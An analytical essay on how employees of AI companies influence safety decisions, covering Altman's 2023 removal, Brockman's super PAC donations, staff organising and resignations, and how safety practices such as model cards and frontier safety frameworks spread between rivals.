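Staff can also embarrass their employer. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies are scared their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He isn't neutral, since he campaigns for more public criticism of AI companies, but OpenAI and Google both made concessions on their non-disparagement clauses within days of bad publicity.

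Some executives already agree with the objectors. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive all signed a staff letter in July 2026 about slowing AI development, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. When such executives act on an objection, it may have persuaded them or given them cover for something they already wanted to do.

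### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The board explained in its announcement, quoted in *Neuron Makers*, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Later reporting, summarised by Transformer, suggested that he had misled one board member into thinking that another wanted to remove Helen Toner, a third member.

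OpenAI's board said it couldn't rely on what Altman told it, which would be a serious problem at any company, whether or not the two sides disagreed about safety and speed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also links the dispute to tensions over OpenAI's change from a cautious research lab into something more like an ordinary startup.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest that afternoon. By Sunday night, OpenAI had appointed Emmett Shear interim chief executive, and Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there, according to the timeline in Creator Economy's *OpenAI*. About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Hundreds threatened to quit, and Altman returned within days, as Goldman (2024) recalls in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*.

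Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board in negotiations, and Platformer points out that Altman's commercial plans would make employees' equity worth millions of dollars. Still, the staff letter probably mattered a great deal, because it meant the board risked being left in charge of a company with almost no staff. Without the letter, OpenAI would have lost two executives to Microsoft and kept nearly everyone else.

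The revolt also weakened one route open to a safety dissenter. The board had the power to replace a chief executive who ignored a warning, but it might not be able to use that power if most of the staff took his side. Some of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, appear not to have signed the letter, although Leike did call on the board to resign. An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which would have made speaking up awkward for anyone who disagreed with 95% of their colleagues.

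### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future, a US super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, supports candidates who oppose tight rules on AI. It had said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and they paid the first half. OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

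At a meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that another executive, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for employees on 1 June. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that the Brockmans' support was personal and that the company didn't direct the group's activities. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". The New York Times reported the message on 30 September.

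This is unusually good evidence of staff influence because Brockman himself mentioned the effect on staff in an internal message. "Forced" may still be a little strong. Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, so he may have had doubts before the May meeting. In an interview that month, he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending. Outsiders have also claimed some of the credit. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned against the super PAC, said "the pressure is working", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

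Staff gained very little from Brockman's concession. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and was spending on at least 48 congressional races in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it another $50 million. A group of OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which is roughly 1% of what Brockman had already given. The concession was also easy for him, since it saved him $25 million and didn't delay any product.

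### OpenAI and the state AI bills

OpenAI researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting state rules to working with lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California.

OpenAI gives a different explanation for the change. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was "a good thing", but that the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and wrote that the company had reconsidered some of them because of "the recent jump in capabilities". Two of the bills deal with independent assessors and auditors of AI, one with children's use of companion chatbots, and one with screening by companies that make DNA to order.

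Both accounts could be true, since executives presumably learn about a jump in capabilities from their researchers. But people close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives were adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. If regulation is coming anyway, a company can do better by shaping it than by opposing it. A few days before Lehane's post, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported three senior hires to work on state policy, which fits that explanation well. The four California bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision.

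A source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, also thought they had a lot of influence, and complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. A White House official, however, called the company an incredible partner. It would help to compare OpenAI with a company that faced the same bills and incidents but had a quieter staff, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

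### Can staff organise?

In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its aims include helping workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that AI researchers form unions or something like them. Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly avoided unions, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). But Alexander thinks AI researchers would have an easier time organising than most, because a company can't easily replace a dozen of them and would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. He also thinks they should hurry, since AI might start to automate their work as early as next year.

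A formal union needs either the employer's agreement or a majority in a secret ballot. The employer then has to bargain in good faith, but it doesn't have to agree to anything. At the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, managers refused to recognise a union voluntarily, and staff then voted for one by 158 to 14, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*. Alexander expects AI staff not to form a formal union, partly because it would have less freedom to campaign on issues outside the workplace.

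They could rely instead on the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on organising at work. It protects "concerted activity", which means two or more workers acting together over their pay or conditions, with or without a union. But a danger to the public isn't a working condition. Alexander concludes that arguing that the end of the world would make AI companies worse places to work probably wouldn't succeed. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could leave out many senior researchers who run teams.

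The table shows how these rules apply to the evaluator and her colleagues. It is only a rough guide, because the answer in a real case would depend on the details.

| What they do | Does the Act protect them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators ask for more staff to finish the tests | Probably | They are acting together over their workload |
| One evaluator objects to the launch on her own | Probably not | She is acting alone, and about the product |
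| The team strikes over understaffing | Yes, with a large gap | The company can't fire them for striking, but it can fill their jobs permanently |
| The team strikes to stop a launch that could endanger hospital patients | Probably not | The danger is to the public |
| The head of the safety team joins either strike | Probably not | The Act excludes supervisors |

Safety demands are sometimes also workplace demands. Staff could strike over whistleblower protections, for example, or the number of people working on safety. Alexander adds that staff could strike over anything they liked if the company needed them too much to fire them. That may be true of top researchers, but striking would be riskier for everyone else.

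Alexander also hopes workers could make agreements that their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI wants to switch to a design that hides more of a model's reasoning, because it expects Anthropic to do so first. Staff at both companies could agree to strike if either built it. He says deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, but concedes that the legality of this one might be borderline, especially if it looked like a private arrangement between the two chief executives.

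In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers cite the July staff letter as a sign that the coordination started months before the chief executives endorsed a slowdown. These are only allegations, but they show that a staff letter could be used as evidence against the employers.

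### Resign or stay?

If the chief executive overrules the evaluator and launches on the original date, the evaluator could resign. People may then take her warning more seriously because she gave something up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and he told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. The evaluator would also stop contributing to work she thinks is reckless, and her resignation might encourage others to speak. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly wrote that Coxon was correct.

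A dissenter who stays will be there for the next launch, when she can see the test results, spot a problem before the public could know about it, and argue with the person who decides. If she resigns, she usually gets the public's attention once, her knowledge then goes out of date, and her replacement may be less worried than she was. At a relatively careful company, she has another reason to stay, which Fortune describes as the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company had better get there first.

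Sometimes a company closes a departing leader's team instead of appointing a replacement. OpenAI shut down its Superalignment team the same week its two leaders resigned in May 2024, and said it was integrating the team's work across its research. Of ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment grants, excluding administrative and communications staff, only three still worked at OpenAI by that May, according to Transformer. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, resigned later that year, and OpenAI disbanded his team too, according to The Obsolete Newsletter.

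These teams may already have been losing influence, so the case for staying may be weaker than it looks. If Leike had stayed and still been short of computing power, he might have kept his title without being able to do the job.

The argument for staying is also weak because almost anyone can use it. A worried researcher at any company can say that the next person would be worse, and keep saying it however badly the company behaves. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes people who would rather do anything else but go to work each morning because they believe that, without them, AI will kill us. The evaluator could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling someone she trusts.

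She could also threaten to resign unless the company meets a specific demand, such as testing the final version of every model. Alexander's contacts recommend talking first to Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to worried tech workers. If the threat succeeds, she can stay at the company, but she has to be willing to leave, and the threat works better if colleagues join her.

No study has measured whether people achieve more by leaving or by staying. The 2024 departures over OpenAI's general direction produced little visible change. The company told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial. Kokotajlo's departure changed only the exit agreement he had refused to sign.

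### What the successful cases have in common

Staff have done best when they wanted something specific that required the company to give up little. Brockman could keep his money, and OpenAI could drop its non-disparagement clause without changing its models. In November 2023, staff asked for much more, but OpenAI's largest backer wanted the same thing. Google gave up more in 2018, when it decided not to renew Project Maven, a military contract that thousands of its staff had protested, but it could still sell its main products as before.

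Companies also make minor concessions to outsiders. After critics attacked a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been promoting, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin writes that the changes Anthropic described would let states set standards for evaluators but still wouldn't let them halt a dangerous model. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure.

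Staff have had less success with requests that would slow down a launch. Two employees warned OpenAI executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, but the company built better monitors only after the attack. This supports the executives who say that incidents changed their minds. The earlier warning may still have helped, because a company can fix a problem faster if its staff have already worked out what to do.

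## How can an idea rejected at one company reach another?

An idea rejected by one AI company can reach a rival through publication, hiring, a company founded by former staff, an outside evaluator who works with both companies, an industry body, or a law. Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example has lost her argument. Her company launched on the original date and still has no rule requiring staff to test the final version of a model. She thinks every developer should have such a rule.

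### The routes

Publication reaches the most people. If a researcher writes a paper showing how much a model can change in its last weeks of training, every rival can read it on the same day. But she may need her employer's permission, as Timnit Gebru found at Google, and a paper usually leaves out practical details, such as how to repeat two weeks of tests in three days. Readers may also agree with the paper and do nothing. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, a survey of research on how new ideas spread, Rogers (1983) concluded that mass media are good for making people aware of an idea, but that they rely more on the opinions of others like themselves who have already tried it when deciding whether to adopt it.

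If a rival hires the researcher who proposed the idea, it gets someone who can answer objections and run the relevant tests. She can bring her skills and her general argument, but she must keep her old company's results confidential. If no rival wants the idea, she could start her own company, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic. She would then have the authority to adopt the idea, but she would need a great deal of money.

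An outside evaluator can carry an idea between companies without anyone changing jobs. METR, for example, has tested models from several developers. An evaluator who sees one company test the final version of its model can ask the next company why it doesn't do the same. Confidentiality agreements may prevent the evaluator from saying where the idea came from, so this route is hard to trace.

Companies can work out common practices through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The members may settle for a version of an idea weak enough for all of them to accept. They also have to be careful about competition law, particularly if the idea would delay everyone's products.

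A law can impose the idea on companies that would never adopt it voluntarily. California's SB 53, for example, applies to large developers regardless of what their executives think of safety frameworks. However, legislators can take years to pass a bill, and its version of the idea may be out of date by then.

### Why some ideas spread faster

Rogers identified five attributes that help explain how fast people adopt an innovation. People adopt it sooner if it seems better than what it replaces, fits their values and needs, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see. Every farmer in one Iowa study tried hybrid seed corn on part of their land before switching fully. In California, the typical owner of solar panels had shown them to about six other people.

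The table applies the five attributes to two safety ideas. One is a published safety report, in which a developer describes a new model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. The other is a promise to halt training if a model becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards.

| Attribute | Published safety report | Promise to halt training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: how much better it seems than current practice | Moderate; it may reassure customers and regulators, at the price of staff time and some embarrassment | Low for the company; it bears the cost of a halt, while the public and its rivals share the benefit |
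| Compatibility: how well it fits existing values, experience and needs | High; researchers already publish papers | Low where the main aim is to build the best model first |
| Complexity: how hard it is to understand and use | Low; a company can copy a rival's format | High; someone must define the danger, detect it and decide when the halt ends |
| Trialability: how far a company can test it on a small scale | High; it can start with one model | Low; a week's pause says little about the cost of six months |
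| Observability: how easily others can see the results | High for the report, lower for the tests behind it | High for the promise, low for whether the company keeps it |

On this analysis, safety reports should spread much faster than halts. But promising to halt is easier than halting, because the company gives up nothing until a model reaches the danger level. Several companies could therefore make the promise quickly even if none of them is ready to keep it.

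Adoption depends on how good an idea seems to the adopter, which may differ from how good it is. This is a particular problem for safety ideas. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) noted that ideas that require people to act now to avoid something unwanted later spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. If a halt prevents a disaster, critics can say the disaster would never have happened. Seat belts took decades to catch on in the United States, while pocket calculators took five or six years. In a Peruvian village, a health worker tried to persuade people to boil their drinking water, but they didn't understand the germ theory behind the advice, and the campaign failed.

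Adopters also change ideas as they take them up, a process Rogers called re-invention. In 1954 he asked an Iowa farmer whether he used a certain weed spray. The farmer described at length the unusual ways he used it, but Rogers just ticked "adopter" on his form. Counting the AI companies that publish safety reports could repeat this mistake, since one report might give full test results and another might only say that the company ran tests.

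The five attributes describe the idea more than the organisation considering it. *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* uses a later model, based on a review of health services research, that adds the organisation's readiness for change and the pressures around it. Both could easily matter more at an AI company than the format of a report.

### What a new recruit brings

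Economists have used patent citations to study how hiring spreads knowledge between companies. A patent cites earlier related inventions, so if a company starts citing the patents of an engineer's former employer after hiring her, some knowledge has probably moved with her. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) used this method in *Learning-by-Hiring* to study engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones.

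*Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Song, 2000), a related paper, shows in detail how the method works. Song listed every engineer named on a semiconductor patent in Korea or Taiwan between 1975 and 1995, then looked for the same names on earlier American patents. He found 78 probable matches and, after removing doubtful ones, kept 28 engineers. They had filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards. He compared the patents they cited after the move with similar patents they hadn't cited, and found that the engineers were building on their old employers' knowledge.

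Song and colleagues found that hiring an engineer brought in more knowledge when the employer was less tied to its own past methods, when the engineer's expertise was very different from what the employer already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's core technology. Moves within a country and moves abroad transferred about the same amount of knowledge.

If the same pattern holds for safety, a rival that has done little testing could learn a lot from the evaluator. She might find it harder to change the rival's launch decisions, which are close to the core of its business. Similarly, Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes how staff may be reluctant to change a company's methods for a newcomer when those methods fit together closely.

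The patent studies may also exaggerate how much hiring matters, because companies don't recruit at random. A company already interested in a technology tends both to read about it and to hire people who know it. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, found that companies cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before hiring them, so they compared the change in citations after each move with the change for similar patents over the same period.

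On this fairer comparison, hiring an inventor still increased a company's use of her earlier inventions by about 202%, but from a very low base. On average, the company went from citing each earlier patent about once every 71 years to once every 25. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own work, and her share stayed high for a surprisingly long time. Inventors who hadn't worked with her accounted for only about a third.

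A rival might test its final models only while the evaluator who proposed the testing works there. This gives her some bargaining power, but a safety rule that depends on one person is fragile. The rival has properly adopted her idea when colleagues who have never met her apply it.

Ideas can also travel back to the company an employee left. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that semiconductor companies that lost staff became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired those staff. So the evaluator's old employer might adopt her rule after all, once former colleagues hear from her that it works.

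All these studies measure patents, and companies don't patent rules about when to launch a product. The studies are good evidence that people carry technical knowledge between companies, but only indirect evidence about safety practices.

### Leaving to start a company

*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects the histories of leading employee spin-offs in the car, semiconductor and laser industries. Many began with an idea that the parent company had turned down. At the carmaker Olds Motor Works, the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a four-cylinder car, and left in 1906 when the owners withdrew support at the last minute. Spectra-Physics, a laser company, considered making a smaller laser for scanners but decided against it. A research manager who had worked on the project left to co-found Uniphase, which became known for its lasers for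 hand-held scanners.

#### The model

Klepper and Thompson then built a mathematical model of such disputes. A company has to choose a strategy, *x*, without knowing the best one, *θ*. Its value is *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², where *A* is the most it could be worth. Because the error is squared, doubling it quadruples the loss in value.

In the model, several managers estimate *θ* from imperfect evidence and honestly share their views, and the company adopts a weighted average of them. If the managers all knew how reliable everyone's evidence was, they would come to agree. But one manager has better evidence than the rest and knows it, while her colleagues treat it as no better than their own, so she still believes the company is making a mistake.

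If her preferred strategy differs from the company's by Δ, she expects the company to lose Δ² from its mistake. She leaves once Δ² is at least *k*, the cost of founding a new company.

In this invented example, five managers with an equal say decide how many weeks to test each new model. The head of safety thinks ten weeks would be best for the company, and the other four think five. They settle on the average, which is six. Suppose the company's loss grows with the square of the error, and an error of one week costs it $10 million in value. The head of safety thinks the error is four weeks, so she puts the loss at 4² × $10 million, or $160 million. Founding a rival would cost $250 million, so she stays. The table shows what could change her mind.

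| Situation | Weeks of testing | Her gap, in weeks | Loss she expects | Cost of founding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five have an equal say | 6 | 4 | $160 million | $250 million | Stays |
| A new chief executive ignores her view | 5 | 5 | $250 million | $250 million | Leaves |
| An investor reduces her costs | 6 | 4 | $160 million | $150 million | Leaves |
| New evidence moves her colleagues to seven weeks | 7.6 | 2.4 | About $58 million | $250 million | Stays |
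| She makes the decision alone | 10 | 0 | Nothing | $250 million | Stays |

When the new chief executive arrives, neither her opinion nor the evidence changes. She leaves because she has lost her influence.

#### What it predicts

The model predicts more spin-offs after a takeover or a change of chief executive, because either can reduce a dissenter's influence. Studies of several industries have found this. The model also predicts that spin-offs become more common as a company ages, then rarer. At first the managers have little evidence to disagree about, and after many years they have so much that their views converge. Among carmakers, laser and semiconductor companies, and law firms, the rate rose until companies were about 14 years old, but studies didn't find this pattern among tyre or disk drive makers.

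In the model, only a company with an unusually well-informed manager can produce a spin-off, so better companies should produce more of them over their lifetimes. Such a company may already be in relative decline when the manager leaves. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early leader in Silicon Valley, produced 24 spin-offs, most of them after internal conflicts had begun to damage it.

The model also predicts that spin-offs will do better than their parents, but Klepper and Thompson admit that this practically follows from their assumption that the dissenter knows more than her colleagues. Some earlier models assumed instead that everyone was overconfident. An overconfident manager would leave too, so a manager's departure doesn't show that she was right.

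The model only partly fits safety disputes. The head of safety in the example thinks ten weeks of testing would make the company more valuable. A real dissenter might accept that longer tests would lose money and still want them, because the people at risk are outside the company. She would then need investors who also cared about those people, or who expected caution to be profitable eventually. The model also assumes that the best strategy never changes. But the right amount of testing probably changes as AI becomes more capable, so there is less reason to expect older AI companies to stop producing spin-offs.

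Some dissenters want to keep an idea their employer is abandoning. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that staff have often started companies to do so. This could describe researchers who think their company used to be careful and has stopped.

### Copying without being convinced

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Walter Powell saw students change from colourful clothes into muted business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and Paul DiMaggio wondered why organisations become so alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), first published in 1983, described three kinds of pressure that make them alike.

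Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a government that passes a law or a large customer that insists on a safety report. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as when a company that doesn't know how to manage a new danger copies one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from professions. Safety researchers who trained together, read the same papers and move between the same few companies will tend to expect similar rules wherever they work. According to Singh and Agrawal, DiMaggio and Powell thought staff movement was an especially important way for innovations to spread among competitors.

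Any of these pressures can spread a practice that doesn't work. According to Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, DiMaggio and Powell argued against the view that organisations become alike because they all seek the most efficient method. Four AI companies might adopt the evaluator's rule because it is good, or because three of them copied the first.

A company that copies a rule for appearances has little reason to follow it. In a 1977 article, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects because looking respectable brings them support and money. Where those structures would interfere with daily work, organisations keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work too closely. This gap between policy and practice is called decoupling, and Ali and colleagues later found it in technology companies' ethics work.

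A rival could decouple the evaluator's rule from its practice by announcing that it tests the final version of every model, then letting managers grant an exception whenever a launch is near. The decoupling doesn't have to be permanent, because once the rule is public, staff can ask why the company isn't following it.

### Few companies and costly ideas

Most of this research covers industries with many companies, so researchers can compare those that adopted an idea with those that didn't. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If two of them adopt a practice in the same month, researchers have too few others for comparison to tell whether that was a coincidence. With so few companies, staff can easily hear what their rivals are doing, which should help ideas spread. But each company can also wait to see whether the others will accept the drawbacks of a practice first.

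Adopters also hoped to profit from many of the ideas in these studies, such as better seeds, smaller lasers or new chips. A safety idea often requires money or time, and the benefit may go to people who never buy the product, so it may not spread as fast as hybrid corn even if it is equally sound.

Research on adoption also has a gap. Rogers complained that his field had studied people's decisions to adopt an idea more than whether they put it into practice or what happened next. Those last two questions cover almost everything that matters about a promise to halt training.

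### When does a dissenter deserve the credit?

Suppose the evaluator joins a rival in March, and in June the rival starts testing the final version of every model. It is tempting to conclude that her idea won in the end. The conclusion is much safer if all of the following are true:

- Her old company overruled her, and didn't just let the idea drop.
- Somebody or something carried it across. This could be the evaluator herself, a paper that the rival's staff read, or an assessor who worked with both companies.
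- The timing fits. The rival changed after the idea arrived and wasn't already preparing to.
- The rival changed its practice. It now runs the tests even when they delay a launch, which is more than announcing a policy.
- Nothing else explains the change better. The main alternatives are a new law, an incident that frightened the company, and someone at the rival having the same idea independently.

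A memo from April in which the rival's managers discuss her proposal would be strong evidence that the rival got the idea from her. A job advertisement from January for someone to "set up final-version testing" would be evidence against this, because the rival would have hired her to carry out a plan it already had. She might still deserve credit for getting the testing set up sooner. If one of the rival's models had caused an accident in May, it would be very hard to say how much of the change was due to her.

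Independent invention is the hardest alternative to rule out, especially for a simple idea like testing the final version, which any competent evaluator might think of. Shared unusual details make it less likely. If she had proposed that staff repeat the tests whenever more than 3% of training remained, and the rival chose the same figure, the rival probably got the idea from her or from someone who had read her proposal.

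Sometimes nobody outside the companies can tell whether a dissenter's idea influenced a rival. Confidentiality agreements hide refused proposals and the people who took them elsewhere, so a lack of public evidence doesn't show that a dissenter had no influence. A law that forced the rival to change isn't always evidence against her influence either. If she testified for the bill, her idea reached the rival through the law.

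## Which ideas carried by departing staff did rivals adopt?

Rivals have adopted several safety ideas associated with people who left Google and OpenAI, but there is little sign that either company had refused them. Model cards, frontier safety frameworks and the research agenda of OpenAI's Superalignment team all reached other companies. In the clearest case of refusal, OpenAI reportedly denied computing power to the Superalignment team, and no rival is known to have promised its own safety researchers a similar share of its computing power.

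### Model cards and training data

A model card is a short document released with an AI model that explains what the model is for and how well it works. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one or two pages per model. Nearly all of its nine authors worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who later lost their jobs there.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that a model card give results for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and race, because an average score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a company tests a face recognition model on 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. The model gets 98% of the first group right and 68% of the second, so it scores 95% overall. A police force that sees only the 95% won't know that the model fails on almost a third of darker-skinned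 people.

The team published the idea of model cards, and Google didn't refuse it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, lists a Google website with example cards for the company's own models. It also lists a writing tool, a guidebook and a course from Hugging Face. The study found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gives developers a selfish reason to write them.

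Mitchell joined Hugging Face after Google fired her, and she may have strengthened the use of model cards there. But the paper proposing them had been public for more than two years by then, so the idea could spread without anyone leaving Google. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that larger corporations in particular had adopted cards for models and data.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their main models. A system card describes a model and its safeguards, such as filters. It can run past 100 pages, many of them about dangers such as help with weapons, and usually gives much less space to how well the model works for different groups of people. Rogers would call this re-invention, because the companies kept publishing test results but changed most of what the results cover.

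#### The part that didn't spread

Gebru and her co-authors urged developers to choose their training data carefully and document it, instead of taking in everything on the web, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of her dispute with Google. Gebru had also proposed "datasheets" for datasets in 2018. Google's stated complaints were about the review deadline and research the paper neglected, and there's no good evidence that managers considered and rejected the paper's proposal about data.

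Most of Google's rivals haven't adopted it either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they tell the public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They were more open about tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often left out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

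The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change. Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators, partly to ask more about where data came from, and they had to collect the information themselves for six companies. Their comparisons of a single company on a single fact are more reliable. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions from training its models, but in 2025 it did not. Energy use was another main concern in *Stochastic Parrots*.

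Mitchell and colleagues made model cards easy for companies to accept. They wrote in their template that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and that companies needn't reveal proprietary training techniques. A company could therefore publish a respectable card without disclosing its training data.

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their data sources secret. A full list would help competitors and copyright holders. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) points out that this secrecy makes it hard to tell which copyrighted material a developer used. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion in 2025.

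The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This summary provides much less information than a documented dataset, and the requirement's link to Gebru's paper is uncertain. Wan and colleagues say the 2023 edition of their own index contributed to the Act's transparency rules, which is a more direct link. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for these models scored slightly higher on the index in 2025, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies.

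### Anthropic's founding

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, and nearly a dozen colleagues. They founded Anthropic. Amodei has said he left over differences of vision and approach, according to NDTV. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by To Vima, describes worries about safety mixed with a long fight over power and credit.

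One of the early disputes was clearly about danger. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually bring them together with the US government. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, saw a way to raise money from this by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

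Other disputes had much less to do with safety. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language model project, and Dario was angry to learn that Brockman and Sam Altman were meeting Barack Obama without him. At a meeting in early 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad feedback about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. The siblings later described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as cited by Fortune (2025).

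When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks at the company, he wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. "Market" companies, such as OpenAI, try to improve the world by selling products, while "public-good" companies research safety and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

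Anthropic's founding fits Klepper and Thompson's model of employee spin-offs fairly well, since Amodei wanted a different strategy and lacked the power to impose it. But the memo, as the Journal describes it, was about a company's purpose and didn't set out dangerous abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. No public evidence shows that OpenAI had rejected a frontier safety framework before Anthropic's founders left.

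### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it would pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. It also wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

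The idea came largely from outside Anthropic. The company said its commitments were in the spirit of a broader framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, were developing. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice" and, in announcing the policy, credited the group with "originating and spearheading" the framework.

Christiano had also worked at OpenAI and left in 2021, according to Transformer. So a former OpenAI employee helped bring the idea to a rival, but he was developing it at a nonprofit two years after leaving, and there's no sign that he had first proposed it to OpenAI. Anthropic's founding still mattered, because it gave ARC Evals a developer willing to go first.

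#### How the frameworks spread

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and a smaller developer, Magic, published a policy that July, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic has since claimed that its own policy encouraged these publications, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

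The order of events supports the view that Anthropic influenced its rivals, although Google DeepMind took eight months to publish its own policy. But all three companies were also hearing from the British government, which promoted what it called responsible capability scaling around its AI safety summit in November 2023, and METR was publicly promoting the idea too. OpenAI was describing its own policy by late October, only five weeks after Anthropic published one, so it may have started work earlier. OpenAI might well have published something similar that winter without Anthropic's example, though the example probably made it harder to publish nothing.

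The effect of governments on the companies that came later is easier to see. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another 13 companies promised to produce frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four companies had published one by September 2024, and twelve had by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Since 17 companies had published or promised a framework, at least five still hadn't published one.

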